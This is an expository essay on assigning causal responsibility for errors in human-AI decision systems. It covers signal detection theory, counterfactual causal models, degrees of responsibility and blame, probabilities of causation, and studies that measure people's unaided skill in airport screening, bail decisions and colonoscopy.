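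Knowing an alert system's error rates can also change how people judge a case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a brain bleed that both a radiologist and an AI system had missed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when the researchers told them how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Error rates belong in the assessment because a competent operator knows them and the 8 percent figure depends on them.

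Baron and Hershey point out, however, that the outcome is sometimes relevant because it can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. If the operator's observation was never recorded, a miss makes it somewhat more likely that there were signs of a signal and that the operator overlooked them. This is a problem for investigators working from incomplete records. In the example, we know the observation was −1.5, so the outcome adds no information about it.

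The outcome can still be evidence about the operator's ability. Suppose the investigators aren't sure whether the operator's d′ is 1.5 or only 0.6. After an alert and an observation of −1.5, the case is a signal 8 percent of the time if d′ is 1.5 and 46 percent of the time if it is 0.6. The miss therefore multiplies the odds that d′ is 0.6 rather than 1.5 by nearly six. If the investigators had put the chance of the lower figure at 10 percent, they should now put it at about 39 percent. The miss is a good reason to test the operator's detection ability, but the score for this decision should change only if the test shows that the assumed d′ was wrong.

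## Would the outcome have been different without the person's action?

The operator's decision to reject the case was reasonable, but it may still have caused the loss. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. To apply the test, investigators must work out what would have happened if the operator had acted differently. A structural causal model gives them explicit rules for doing so.

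### The event as a set of equations

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable it explains, which gives the variable's value in terms of whatever directly influences it. Background variables, such as random errors, come from outside the model and have no equation. The running example has three: S, which is 1 for a signal and 0 for noise; u_A, the random error in what the alert system observes; and u_H, the random error in what the operator observes. The rest follows from these rules:

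- *Alert.* The system raises an alert if 2.0 × S + u_A is above 1.49.
- *Evidence.* The operator observes e = 1.5 × S + u_H.
- *Decision.* The operator accepts if e is above −0.15 after an alert, or above 2.15 after silence.
- *Loss.* A miss occurs if S = 1 and the operator rejects.

Under each rule, changing e can change the decision, but not the other way around.

To answer a question about what would have happened, an investigator takes three steps:

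1. Work out the background values from what did happen. The case was a signal and the operator observed −1.5, so u_H was −3.0. Only about 1 signal in 740 produces a reading that low. The alert shows that u_A was above −0.51, but not what it was.
2. Delete the rule for the variable in question and give that variable a fixed value instead.
3. Apply the remaining rules with the same background values.

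If the decision is set to "accept", S is still 1 and there is no miss. The rejection therefore passes the but-for test. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) states the test formally. The action and the outcome must both have happened, some alternative to the action must prevent the outcome, and changing only part of the action must not be enough to prevent it. The last condition keeps irrelevant details, such as what the operator was drinking, out of the cause.

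The same steps answer other questions about the event.

| What changes | What the operator or system does | Is the loss avoided? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| The alert system acts alone | Accepts | Yes |
| There is no alert system | Rejects | No |
| The system stays silent | Rejects | No |
| An equally skilled colleague decides on the same evidence | Rejects | No |
| An equally skilled colleague makes a fresh observation | Usually accepts | With a probability of 95% |
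| The system shows its score as well as the alert | Usually rejects | With a probability of 17% |

The last two answers are probabilities because the model does not fix every background value. A fresh observation means drawing a new u_H, and this operator accepts 95 percent of signals after an alert. In the last row, the system's score is uncertain. With e = −1.5, the operator should accept only if the score is above about 3.2, and 17 percent of the signals that trigger an alert have a score that high.

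The 95 percent shows that the operator was unlucky, not careless, because it applies only if the case was a signal, which nobody knew at the time. The same colleague would have accepted an alert on a noise case 56 percent of the time. An inquiry could easily misuse the 95 percent as evidence of carelessness.

The figure is also correct only if the misleading reading had nothing to do with the case, but some frauds look innocent to everyone. Suppose half the variance in operators' errors comes from the case and half from the individual observation. The reading of −3.0 standard deviations is then evidence that this case was deceptive, and a colleague's chance of avoiding the loss falls from 95 to about 57 percent. If all the variance came from the case, the colleague would also observe −1.5 and reject it. Investigators can test this by showing the case to other operators who don't know how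 it ended.

### When one change is not enough

The but-for test fails when more than one thing would have produced the outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses the example of two snipers whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death by holding fire, so neither shot is a but-for cause, yet both snipers are clearly responsible.

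Alert systems can have the same structure. Suppose a bank blocks a payment only if the alert system and the operator both label it a signal. Neither does, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. The bank would still have let the payment through if just one of them had labeled it a signal, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how far an action was from making the difference. They look for the smallest number of other changes, N, after which the outcome would depend on the action, and define

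$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

In the bank's case, the operator's answer would have determined the outcome if the alert had been "signal". That is one change, so N is 1 and the operator scores 1/2. By the same reasoning, the alert system also scores 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter for the winner scores 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each voter for the winner would score 1. An action scores 0 if no permitted set of changes makes it a cause.

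The scores can add up to more than 1. If the bank blocked a payment whenever either party said "signal", correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss, and both would score 1. A score can also depend on how much detail the model includes. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that includes only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0.

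In the running example, where the operator makes the final decision, the rejection scores 1 and the alert scores 0. Any operator who rejected this signal would have scored 1, whatever they had observed, so the score gives no information beyond who made the final decision.

Douer and Meyer considered this measure in 2018 and rejected it. They objected that it is deterministic, that it applies only to a known set of actions with a known outcome, and that people and machines mostly work interdependently, as neither full substitutes nor full complements. These are good reasons not to use it in design, because a designer needs an average over future events.

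These reasons are weaker after an event. The actions and the outcome are then known, which removes one objection. Much of the randomness has also been resolved, and an investigator can assign probabilities to whatever remains uncertain, as with the system's score in the table. Interdependence is still partly a problem. Suppose the running example's system stays silent on a signal and the operator observes 1.0. The operator rejects, but would have accepted after an alert. The equations can represent this dependence, and they give both the silence and the rejection a score of 1. But these scores do not divide responsibility between the system and the operator, which is what Douer and Meyer wanted a measure to do.

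The formula also counts changes without accounting for how likely they were, a weakness that matters more for past events. In the bank that requires two "signal" labels, an alert system scores 1/2 for a miss whether it misses three signals in ten or three in ten thousand.

### What the operator could have expected

Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for cases where someone could not have known what their action would do. The *degree of blame* is the person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

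The operator in the running example had good reason to put the probability of a signal at 8 percent. Rejecting the case would cause a miss if and only if it was a signal, so the operator's degree of blame for the miss is 0.08. An operator who rejected the same alert without looking at any other evidence would have a degree of blame of 0.72.

Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care about what someone should have known rather than what they did know. They describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor was unaware of this side effect, their degree of blame is 0 given their own beliefs, but high given the beliefs they would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if the bank's procedures required a phone call to the customer that would have revealed the fraud,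 the operator's degree of blame is close to 1.

Accepting the case would have had a degree of blame of 0.92 for a false alarm, so every available action had some degree of blame for some outcome. The measure does not include how good or bad each outcome is, so choosing between the actions requires the payoffs, which the reasonableness score includes.

### When acting might not have helped

So far we have assumed that accepting a signal always prevents the loss. In practice, a bank may block a payment and find that the fraudster has already taken the money by another route. Pearl's *probability of necessity* covers such cases. For a rejected alert, it is

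$$PN=P(\text{no loss if accepted}\mid\text{rejected and lost})$$

When an operator rejects an alert and the outcome is bad, the probability that accepting it would have led to a good outcome is 1 if accepting always works. Otherwise, this probability has to be estimated from other cases, which is difficult because nobody sees the same case both accepted and rejected. Tian and Pearl (2000) show what data can establish about it in *Probabilities of Causation*.

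Suppose a bank looks back at 1,000 flagged payments that were all fraudulent.

| Analyst's decision | Payments | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 285 (30%) |
| Let through | 50 | 45 (90%) |

This calculation assumes for now that the frauds the analysts let through were no harder to stop than the others. Blocking those 50 would then have led to 15 losses and no loss in the other 35 cases. Five of the 50 ended without a loss anyway, so blocking would have prevented between 30 and 35 of the 45 losses. This puts the probability of necessity between 67 and 78 percent. The higher figure requires blocking to have caused a loss in the five harmless cases, perhaps by provoking the fraudster into trying something else. If blocking never causes a loss, the probability is 67 percent, which is one minus the ratio of the loss rate with blocking to the loss rate without it.

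The assumption about difficulty is doubtful, because frauds that look innocent to an analyst may also be the work of more capable criminals. The bank could check it by automatically blocking every flagged payment for a while. Suppose it still loses money on 31 percent of the frauds, or 310 in 1,000. The 950 frauds that analysts would have blocked account for 285 of those losses, so the other 25 must come from the 50 they would have let through. Blocking would then have saved only 25 of those 50, and the probability of necessity is between 44 and 56 percent.

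A difference of one percentage point, between 30 and 31, has lowered the minimum from 67 to 44 percent. Tian and Pearl explain that the formula divides the error by the share of cases in which the action and the outcome both occurred, which here is only 4.5 percent. Sampling error grows in the same way. With 1,000 frauds in the log and 1,000 in the trial, the standard error of the difference in losses is about 21, and the difference is only 20, so these data could not rule out that blocking would have prevented none of the 45 losses. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how many cases such estimates need.

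Without an assumption about which cases people chose to act on, a log alone or an experiment alone leaves the probability of necessity anywhere from 0 to 1. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much the two can establish together. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users die and 28 of the 1,000 non-users die. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the non-users' deaths already account for all 28. Both users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 100 percent, even though the small difference in the experiment seems to favour the manufacturer.

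*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some combinations of outcomes, which can narrow the range further. A bank, for example, might record how fast each fraudster moved the money, if this affects both the analyst's decision and the chance of recovery. But the probability of necessity still describes cases of a certain kind, and cases with the same records may differ in ways that matter.

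### Comparing one arrangement with another

The measures so far apply to particular actions. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, begin with the arrangement under which people and an AI work, and move from there to single errors. They take an action a, such as introducing an AI, and an alternative a′, such as leaving everything to people, and calculate how much a raises the probability of a bad outcome:

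$$\delta(a,a')=\max\{0,\;P(\text{bad outcome}\mid a)-P(\text{bad outcome}\mid a')\}$$

They call this the degree of blameworthiness. They then multiply it by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the expected cost of a decision under each arrangement. An arrangement that saves money can therefore receive less blame for the same harm. Whoever uses the method has to supply the discount function.

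In the running example, the operator and the alert system together miss a signal in 5.2 percent of all cases, and the system alone does so in 6.1 percent. Having the operator decide therefore has a blameworthiness of zero for misses, while removing the operator would have a blameworthiness of 0.9 percentage points.

The result depends on which outcome counts as bad. If it is a miss, then given what the operator knew in this event, rejecting raised the probability of a bad outcome by 8 percentage points compared with accepting. If it is any wrong decision, rejecting had an 8 percent chance of producing one and accepting had a 92 percent chance, so the blameworthiness of rejecting is zero and that of accepting would have been 84 percentage points. Investigators who hear only about misses will tend to use the first definition.

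For a single error, Qi and colleagues switch from probabilities to categories. They consider an AI that decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. The categories depend on whether the person working alone would have made the same error and whether the AI passed the case on. They tried the method on chest X-rays with suspected pneumonia, using a stronger image classifier in place of the doctor and a weaker one as the AI.

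| Would the person alone have made the error? | Did the AI pass the case on? | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for passing cases on | 83 |
| No | No | The AI and that designer | 73 |

The 83 errors in the middle row fail the but-for test, since passing those cases to the person would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because they judge the AI by what it could be expected to know. They reason that the AI could not predict that the person would also be wrong, so it should have considered asking for help. This view of duty is defensible, but they build it into the table as a fixed rule rather than calculating it from the information anyone actually had. That rule determines who is held responsible for more than half of the 158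 errors.

The categories fit an alert system poorly. An alert in the running example is evidence of a signal, whereas in the X-ray system passing a case on means only that the AI is unsure. The running event would fall in the top row, because the unaided operator would also have rejected and the system did alert the operator to the case. The operator would then be solely responsible, and the fact that the alert was right would play no part. For the earlier observation of 1.8, an operator should accept when working alone but reject when the system is silent. If that case was a signal, the system and its designer would be responsible for the miss under the framework, which seems right, provided the operator had good reason to trust the silence.

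To use the framework, an investigator needs to know the error rates under both arrangements and, for each error, what the person would have decided alone. The framework then gives the difference in the probability of error between the arrangements and a list of the parties responsible for each error. The framework does not cover sequences of decisions.

### Decisions that depend on earlier decisions

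Many failures develop over several decisions. Suppose a nurse mutes an alarm at nine o'clock, the patient deteriorates, and someone else changes the treatment at ten. If the nurse had not muted the alarm, the later decisions might have been different too, so an investigator can't work out what would have happened by changing only the first decision.

Triantafyllou and colleagues model such sequences as a process in which several agents act in turn, each with only part of the information. In their example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have done so later if the water had not already been poisoned. Changing the first act alone would not save the victim. Under a strict but-for test, the cause of death is therefore the combination of poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time, which is absurd.

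A refinement by Halpern and Pearl lets an investigator hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. This solves the assassin case but creates problems in others. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. If the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the bodyguard had no control over the result, because the assassin would have reacted to any choice the bodyguard made.

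Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore keep track of what each agent knew when they acted. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined sequence. If it would have been different, they treat the agent's later action as a condition of the comparison instead. They also require the cause and its conditions to contain nothing unnecessary, so the bodyguard's action does not count as a cause.

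They also change the scoring. Suppose the nurse would have repeated the mistake and muted the alarm at ten if it had still been sounding. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives this nurse a responsibility of 1/2, because a second action would also have to change for the outcome to differ. A nurse who would have muted it only once gets 1. The revised score doesn't count an agent's own later actions among the necessary changes, so both nurses get 1. It can also average over all the causes an agent took part in, using weights the investigator chooses.

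Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected for these problems in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. The largest total change in the agents' scores was between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the scoring method. Their method produces a list of causes and a score for each agent, but it requires a complete model of the process, every agent's decision rule and information, and all the background values. These inputs are available in a simulation, but usually not in a hospital.

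In a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) break down how an early decision affected the outcome. They simulate a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given the patient drugs to raise blood pressure rather than mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success. They attribute about 46 percent of the override's effect to the different decisions that the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards, and 54 percent to the direct change in the patient's condition. They then divide the first part between the clinician and the AI using Shapley values, and the second among the patient's successive states.

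The division helps the hospital decide what to fix. If most of the effect had run through the AI's later recommendations, the hospital would have reason to examine how the AI responds to a change of treatment, as well as the decision at step 10. But the 82 percent figure depends on an assumption about how chance events would have carried over into the alternative history. Models that fit the same records equally well can give different answers, just as the bank's log was consistent with anything from 67 to 78 percent. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues choose among these models by assuming that the random influences act in a consistent order, which the records alone can't confirm.

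### Limiting someone else's options

For people and machines that share a space, such as pedestrians and delivery robots, responsibility may have more to do with what one party left the other able to do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure this directly. They simulate all the ways a pedestrian could speed up, slow down or turn over a short period and count how many avoid a collision. They do this once with the robot's actual movement and once with the movement that norms would lead one to expect, such as continuing straight ahead. If V is the size of the pedestrian's set of safe options, the robot's score is

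$$\text{FeAR}=\frac{V_{\text{expected}}-V_{\text{actual}}}{V_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose 80 percent of the pedestrian's possible movements would have been safe if the robot had gone straight, but only 20 percent are safe when it cuts across. The robot then scores 0.75. A score of 1 means the robot left no safe movement, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it gave the pedestrian more room than expected. The method cuts off scores below −1. The robot can score highly even if there is no collision.

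The calculation uses positions, speeds, obstacles and the expected movement, but not anyone's beliefs or decision rules. That makes it practical for vehicles, though the choice of expected movement can change the result. It would be of little use for an alert that only gives information. In the running example, the operator could accept or reject with or without an alert, so the alert took away no options and would score zero, even though it can change the decision.

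### Auditing a recorded chain of commands

All of these methods take the record of events as given. After an expensive failure, the people who kept the record may have reasons to alter it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine a causal analysis with a record that is hard to falsify, for use in factories and similar places where several AI agents, robots and people give each other commands. The method works as follows:

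1. Each party signs every message, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages so that later changes are detectable.
2. After a failure, the operator of the system defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.
3. The audit discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. It scores the remaining ones by a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A required command that nobody sent, such as an order to stop, also counts as a possible cause.
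5. It reruns the events without each supposed cause and reports only those whose removal makes the outcome sufficiently less likely.
6. For each party, it reports which duties applied, whether the party breached them, how far the party's conduct caused the outcome, and how much harm resulted.

Missing messages widen the range of possible scores, but they are not grounds for clearing anyone. If a party broke a rule but this did not affect the outcome, the finding is breach without causation.

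On failures by teams of language models solving mathematics problems, the method's average error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, the method assigned no blame, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even though they could answer "none". However, the tests took the true responsibility from the same kind of duty-based causal score that the method calculates, so they show that it applies its definition of responsibility accurately, but not whether that definition is right.

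A human operator is the hardest part of such a chain to audit. An exact rerun requires components that behave identically each time, which people don't. It also requires a record of everything that influenced the decision, but the record would include the operator's observation of −1.5 only if the operator had written it down. If the record contained only the alert and the rejection, the audit could establish that the rejection caused the loss, but not why the operator rejected the alert.

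Whether the operator was at fault would then depend on the duty the organisation had registered. If the duty was to act on every alert, the operator breached it and the breach caused the loss. If the duty was to act whenever the probability of a signal exceeded 40 percent, a recorded observation of −1.5 would show that the operator complied. Du and Chen found that changing the standard but not the causal facts reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 percent of cases. They also prove that if people can follow every duty and still make honest mistakes, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who complied and catch every wrong decision that caused harm.

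## How can the person's unaided ability be measured?

The calculations so far use an unaided d′ of 1.5 for the operator. In practice, an analyst has to estimate this value, and the log of past decisions is misleading because the operator made them after seeing the alert. With the alert, the operator in the running example accepts 73.9 percent of signals and 5.3 percent of noise cases. An analyst who mistook these for unaided rates would calculate a d′ of 2.26 and an average human share of 58 percent instead of 42 percent.

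In theory, the analyst can avoid this by separating cases with an alert from those without. Within each group the alert status is the same, so only the operator's own evidence distinguishes signals from noise, and both groups give a d′ of 1.5. But this works only if the operator and the alert system err independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cases with an alert give a d′ of about 0.8, because noise that sets off the alert tends to look suspicious to the operator too. The operator may also look harder at flagged cases.

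It is safer to observe how the operator decides without the alert. An organisation can test operators with the alert switched off, record their judgement before they see the alert, plant cases whose answer it knows, or withhold the alert at random.

### From test results to d′

Suppose the operator judges 250 old cases without an alert. Of these, 50 are signals and 200 are noise. The operator accepts 27 of the signals (54 percent) and 16 of the noise cases (8 percent). The estimate is

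$$d' = z(TPR) - z(FPR)$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. Here z(0.54) is 0.10 and z(0.08) is −1.41, so d′ is about 1.5. If the operator makes no false alarms at all, z is infinite, and testers usually add half a case to each count to get a usable figure.

A different sample of cases would have given a somewhat different result. The usual approximation for the standard error is

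$$SE^2=\frac{TPR(1-TPR)}{n_S\,\varphi(z_{TPR})^2}+\frac{FPR(1-FPR)}{n_N\,\varphi(z_{FPR})^2}$$

where n_S and n_N are the numbers of signals and noise cases and φ is the height of the bell curve at each position. The two terms are 0.032 and 0.017, which gives a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 percent interval for d′ from 1.07 to 1.93. The next table shows how much this matters for the running example.

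| | d′ = 1.07 | d′ = 1.5 | d′ = 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human share | 23% | 42% | 53% |
| Added value per case | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a signal in the event | 22% | 8% | 2% |

The test is too small to show whether the operator's share is a quarter or a half, or whether employing the operator is worth 0.15 or 0.99 per case. It is still enough to judge the event, because rejecting was the better choice if the operator's d′ was above about 0.72.

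Four times as many cases would halve the width of the interval for d′ and put the average human share between 34 and 49 percent. That takes 200 signals. If only 1 case in 100 is a signal, an organisation would have to go through about 20,000 ordinary cases to find them.

Changes in ability are even harder to detect. The d′ measured in two tests of 250 cases has to differ by about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a fall from 1.5 to 1.0, which would halve the average human share, could easily go unnoticed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes a similar calculation for people who check work for errors. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures the square of d′ only to within about 0.8, while the paper's illustration has it declining by 0.37 per period, which for the operator in the running example would be a fall in d′ from 1.5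 to 1.37. The paper suggests using more cases, repeating the test or pooling results across a team. Pooling can show that a team is getting worse, but it can't establish the d′ of the member whose decision is under investigation.

### Testing with the alert switched off

A separate test is useful because the organisation knows the right answer to every case, but it differs from the job. People who know they are being tested may concentrate harder, and old cases with a settled answer may be easier than everyday ones.

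Tests also usually contain a larger share of signals than the job does, which changes where a sensible operator puts the cutoff. With the example's payoffs and a d′ of 1.5, an unaided operator should accept 85 percent of signals if half the cases are signals, 54 percent if a fifth are, and 2 percent if 1 in 100 is. The hit rate (another name for the true positive rate) in a test therefore does not predict the hit rate on the job. In theory d′ is the same in both, but to calculate it the tester must also count false alarms.

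*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes that clinicians regularly handle some matched cases without AI, which it calls "AI-off anchors". Clinicians tend to get more help with difficult cases, so without matching, those who rely heavily on the AI could look less able simply because they see harder patients.

### Judging before seeing the alert

An organisation can also have operators record a judgement on each real case before they see the alert and make a final decision. This produces a large unaided sample under working conditions. It also lets an analyst check whether the operator and the system err independently. If they do, the operator should catch, before seeing the alert, 54 percent of the signals that the system flagged and 54 percent of those it missed. If the operator does much better on the flagged ones, the errors overlap.

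The pairs of judgements also show how the alert changes people's minds. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians abandoned a correct first judgement in about 5 percent of cases after seeing wrong automated advice. In a log of only final decisions, these cases would look the same as ones the clinicians would have got wrong without the advice.

The procedure takes extra time, and operators who know that an alert is coming may not put much effort into their first answer. Others may stick to that answer because they have committed to it, so the measurement would change the aided decisions as well. The procedure is also impossible when the alert calls the operator to the case, as a bedside alarm does. Otherwise, operators should record how confident they are rather than just "signal" or "noise", since a yes/no answer loses most of the value of their evidence.

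### Planted cases in airport screening

Airports test security officers with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the officers worked unaided.

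Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many planted images an officer must see before the hit rate is a reliable score. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers and not from luck. They split each officer's images into two random halves, calculated how closely the two scores agreed across officers, and repeated this 10,000 times. Reliability grew with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

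$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A longer test measures unaided ability more reliably. In the first six months, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Scores that have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images.

By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images and reaching 0.9 took 728, more than any officer had seen in that time. Average hit rates had risen until many officers scored near the maximum, so their scores differed less. Either the officers had improved or they had learned to recognise the images, and the data can't show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

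The study also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than on planted images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing officers but overestimate how many real threats officers would find.

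The main gap for these measures is that the programme recorded no usable false alarm rate. An officer who catches 90 percent of threats has a d′ of 3.3 if they also flag 2 percent of harmless bags, but only 2.1 if they flag 20 percent. The airport knew the total number of bags officers had rejected, but many of those contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers had not unpacked. Some systems insert complete images of bags, including harmless ones, and can therefore measure both hit and false alarm rates.

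A bank could plant fictitious transactions in the same way, but to measure unaided ability it would have to keep its alert system from flagging them. Analysts who assumed that the system had checked these transactions and found nothing suspicious would raise their cutoff, and in the running example their hit rate would fall from 54 to 26 percent. Their false alarm rate would fall too. If the bank also planted harmless transactions to measure that rate, it would still get a d′ of 1.5.

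### Withholding the aid at random

Randomly withholding a system's output in real cases shows what people decide without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to study the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime if released. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided 1,891 first-arrest cases and saw the assessment in a random half of them. The judge could require cash bail or release the person without a deposit.

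Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's decision differed from the assessment's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30 percent) when the judge did not have the assessment, and in 232 of 948 cases (24 percent) when the judge did. So the recommendation had some influence, but the judge would have agreed with it most of the time anyway.

Finding out whether the judge was right is harder. In this study, requiring bail was correct if the person would have committed a new crime after release without a deposit. Court records show what happened to the people the judge released, but nobody can know how the others would have behaved. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have a known answer. It prevents anyone from calculating the judge's true positive rate, false positive rate or d′ from these data, even in the half without the assessment.

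Randomisation solves part of the problem because, apart from chance, the two halves contain the same proportion of people who would commit no crime if released. Each additional person of this kind whom the judge releases therefore means one fewer unnecessary bail. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the assessment, the judge releases 600 people who commit no crime, and with it, 615. The assessment would have prevented 15 unnecessary bails, although nobody knows how many remain. If the number of released people who commit a crime also falls from 150 to 145, the assessment would have prevented 20 errors in all.

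In the experiment, the assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The algorithm never decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower bounds for how it would have compared with the judge. The bounds were narrow enough to show that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge had released many people for whom the algorithm recommended bail, and the records show how they behaved after release.

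Which of the two is better depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with a release followed by a new crime. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge alone was clearly preferable. If the ratio is lower, the data are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model, make the same decisions, and it too was harsher than the judge. That model is now old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. The analysis covers only about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

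The judge's advantage may not be typical. *Man and machine* describes a 2018 comparison in which an algorithm's simulated decisions were better than those of judges, who struggled most with high-risk defendants. Even a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges. This suggests the judges lost accuracy by treating similar cases differently, which lowers d′.

### When missed signals stay hidden

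Selective labels can also make an operator look far more able than they are. Suppose the bank in the running example investigates only the transactions that the unaided operator accepts. Out of 1,000 cases, these are 108 frauds and 64 false alarms, and the operator misses another 92 frauds. If only 20 of those missed frauds are ever discovered, the hit rate appears to be 84 percent and d′ appears to be 2.5.

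The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the rejected cases. The operator rejects 828 cases, 11 percent of which are frauds, so a sample of 200 would contain about 22 frauds. Scaling this up gives an estimate of 91 missed frauds, very close to the true number. This is expensive, because nearly nine in ten of the investigations find nothing. It may also be unacceptable when checking a case requires a biopsy.

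### Whether people lose skill by relying on the aid

A measurement of unaided ability can go out of date if operators lose practice. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI but continued to perform some examinations without it. Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

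This detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors. If 40 percent of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' hit rate fell from 71 to 56 percent. But the figures would be the same if the hit rate stayed at 71 percent and the proportion of patients with adenomas fell from 40 to 32 percent. The patients differed somewhat between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

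*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The figures weaken this objection. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20 percent, which is nearly the same relative drop as in the main result. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but there were only about 90 of them, too few to rule out a decline of that size.

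A newer trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but they had also gained up to a year and a half of practice and saw different patients. The adjusted difference was close to zero. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish one but not a moderate drop.

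The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI in other examinations, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the aid is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to an operator who works with an alert every day. A temporary loss would also mean that a test some months after an incident, when the operator has been working without the system, could overestimate their ability at the time of the incident. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

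Outside medicine, most experiments look at skills people are still learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker to begin with. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews randomised experiments, which avoid this problem. In several, people who had used AI for mathematics, reading or programming did worse than others when tested without it. The review concludes that these results do not establish lasting skill loss. In one of the experiments, a tutoring system that gave structured help largely avoided the harm.

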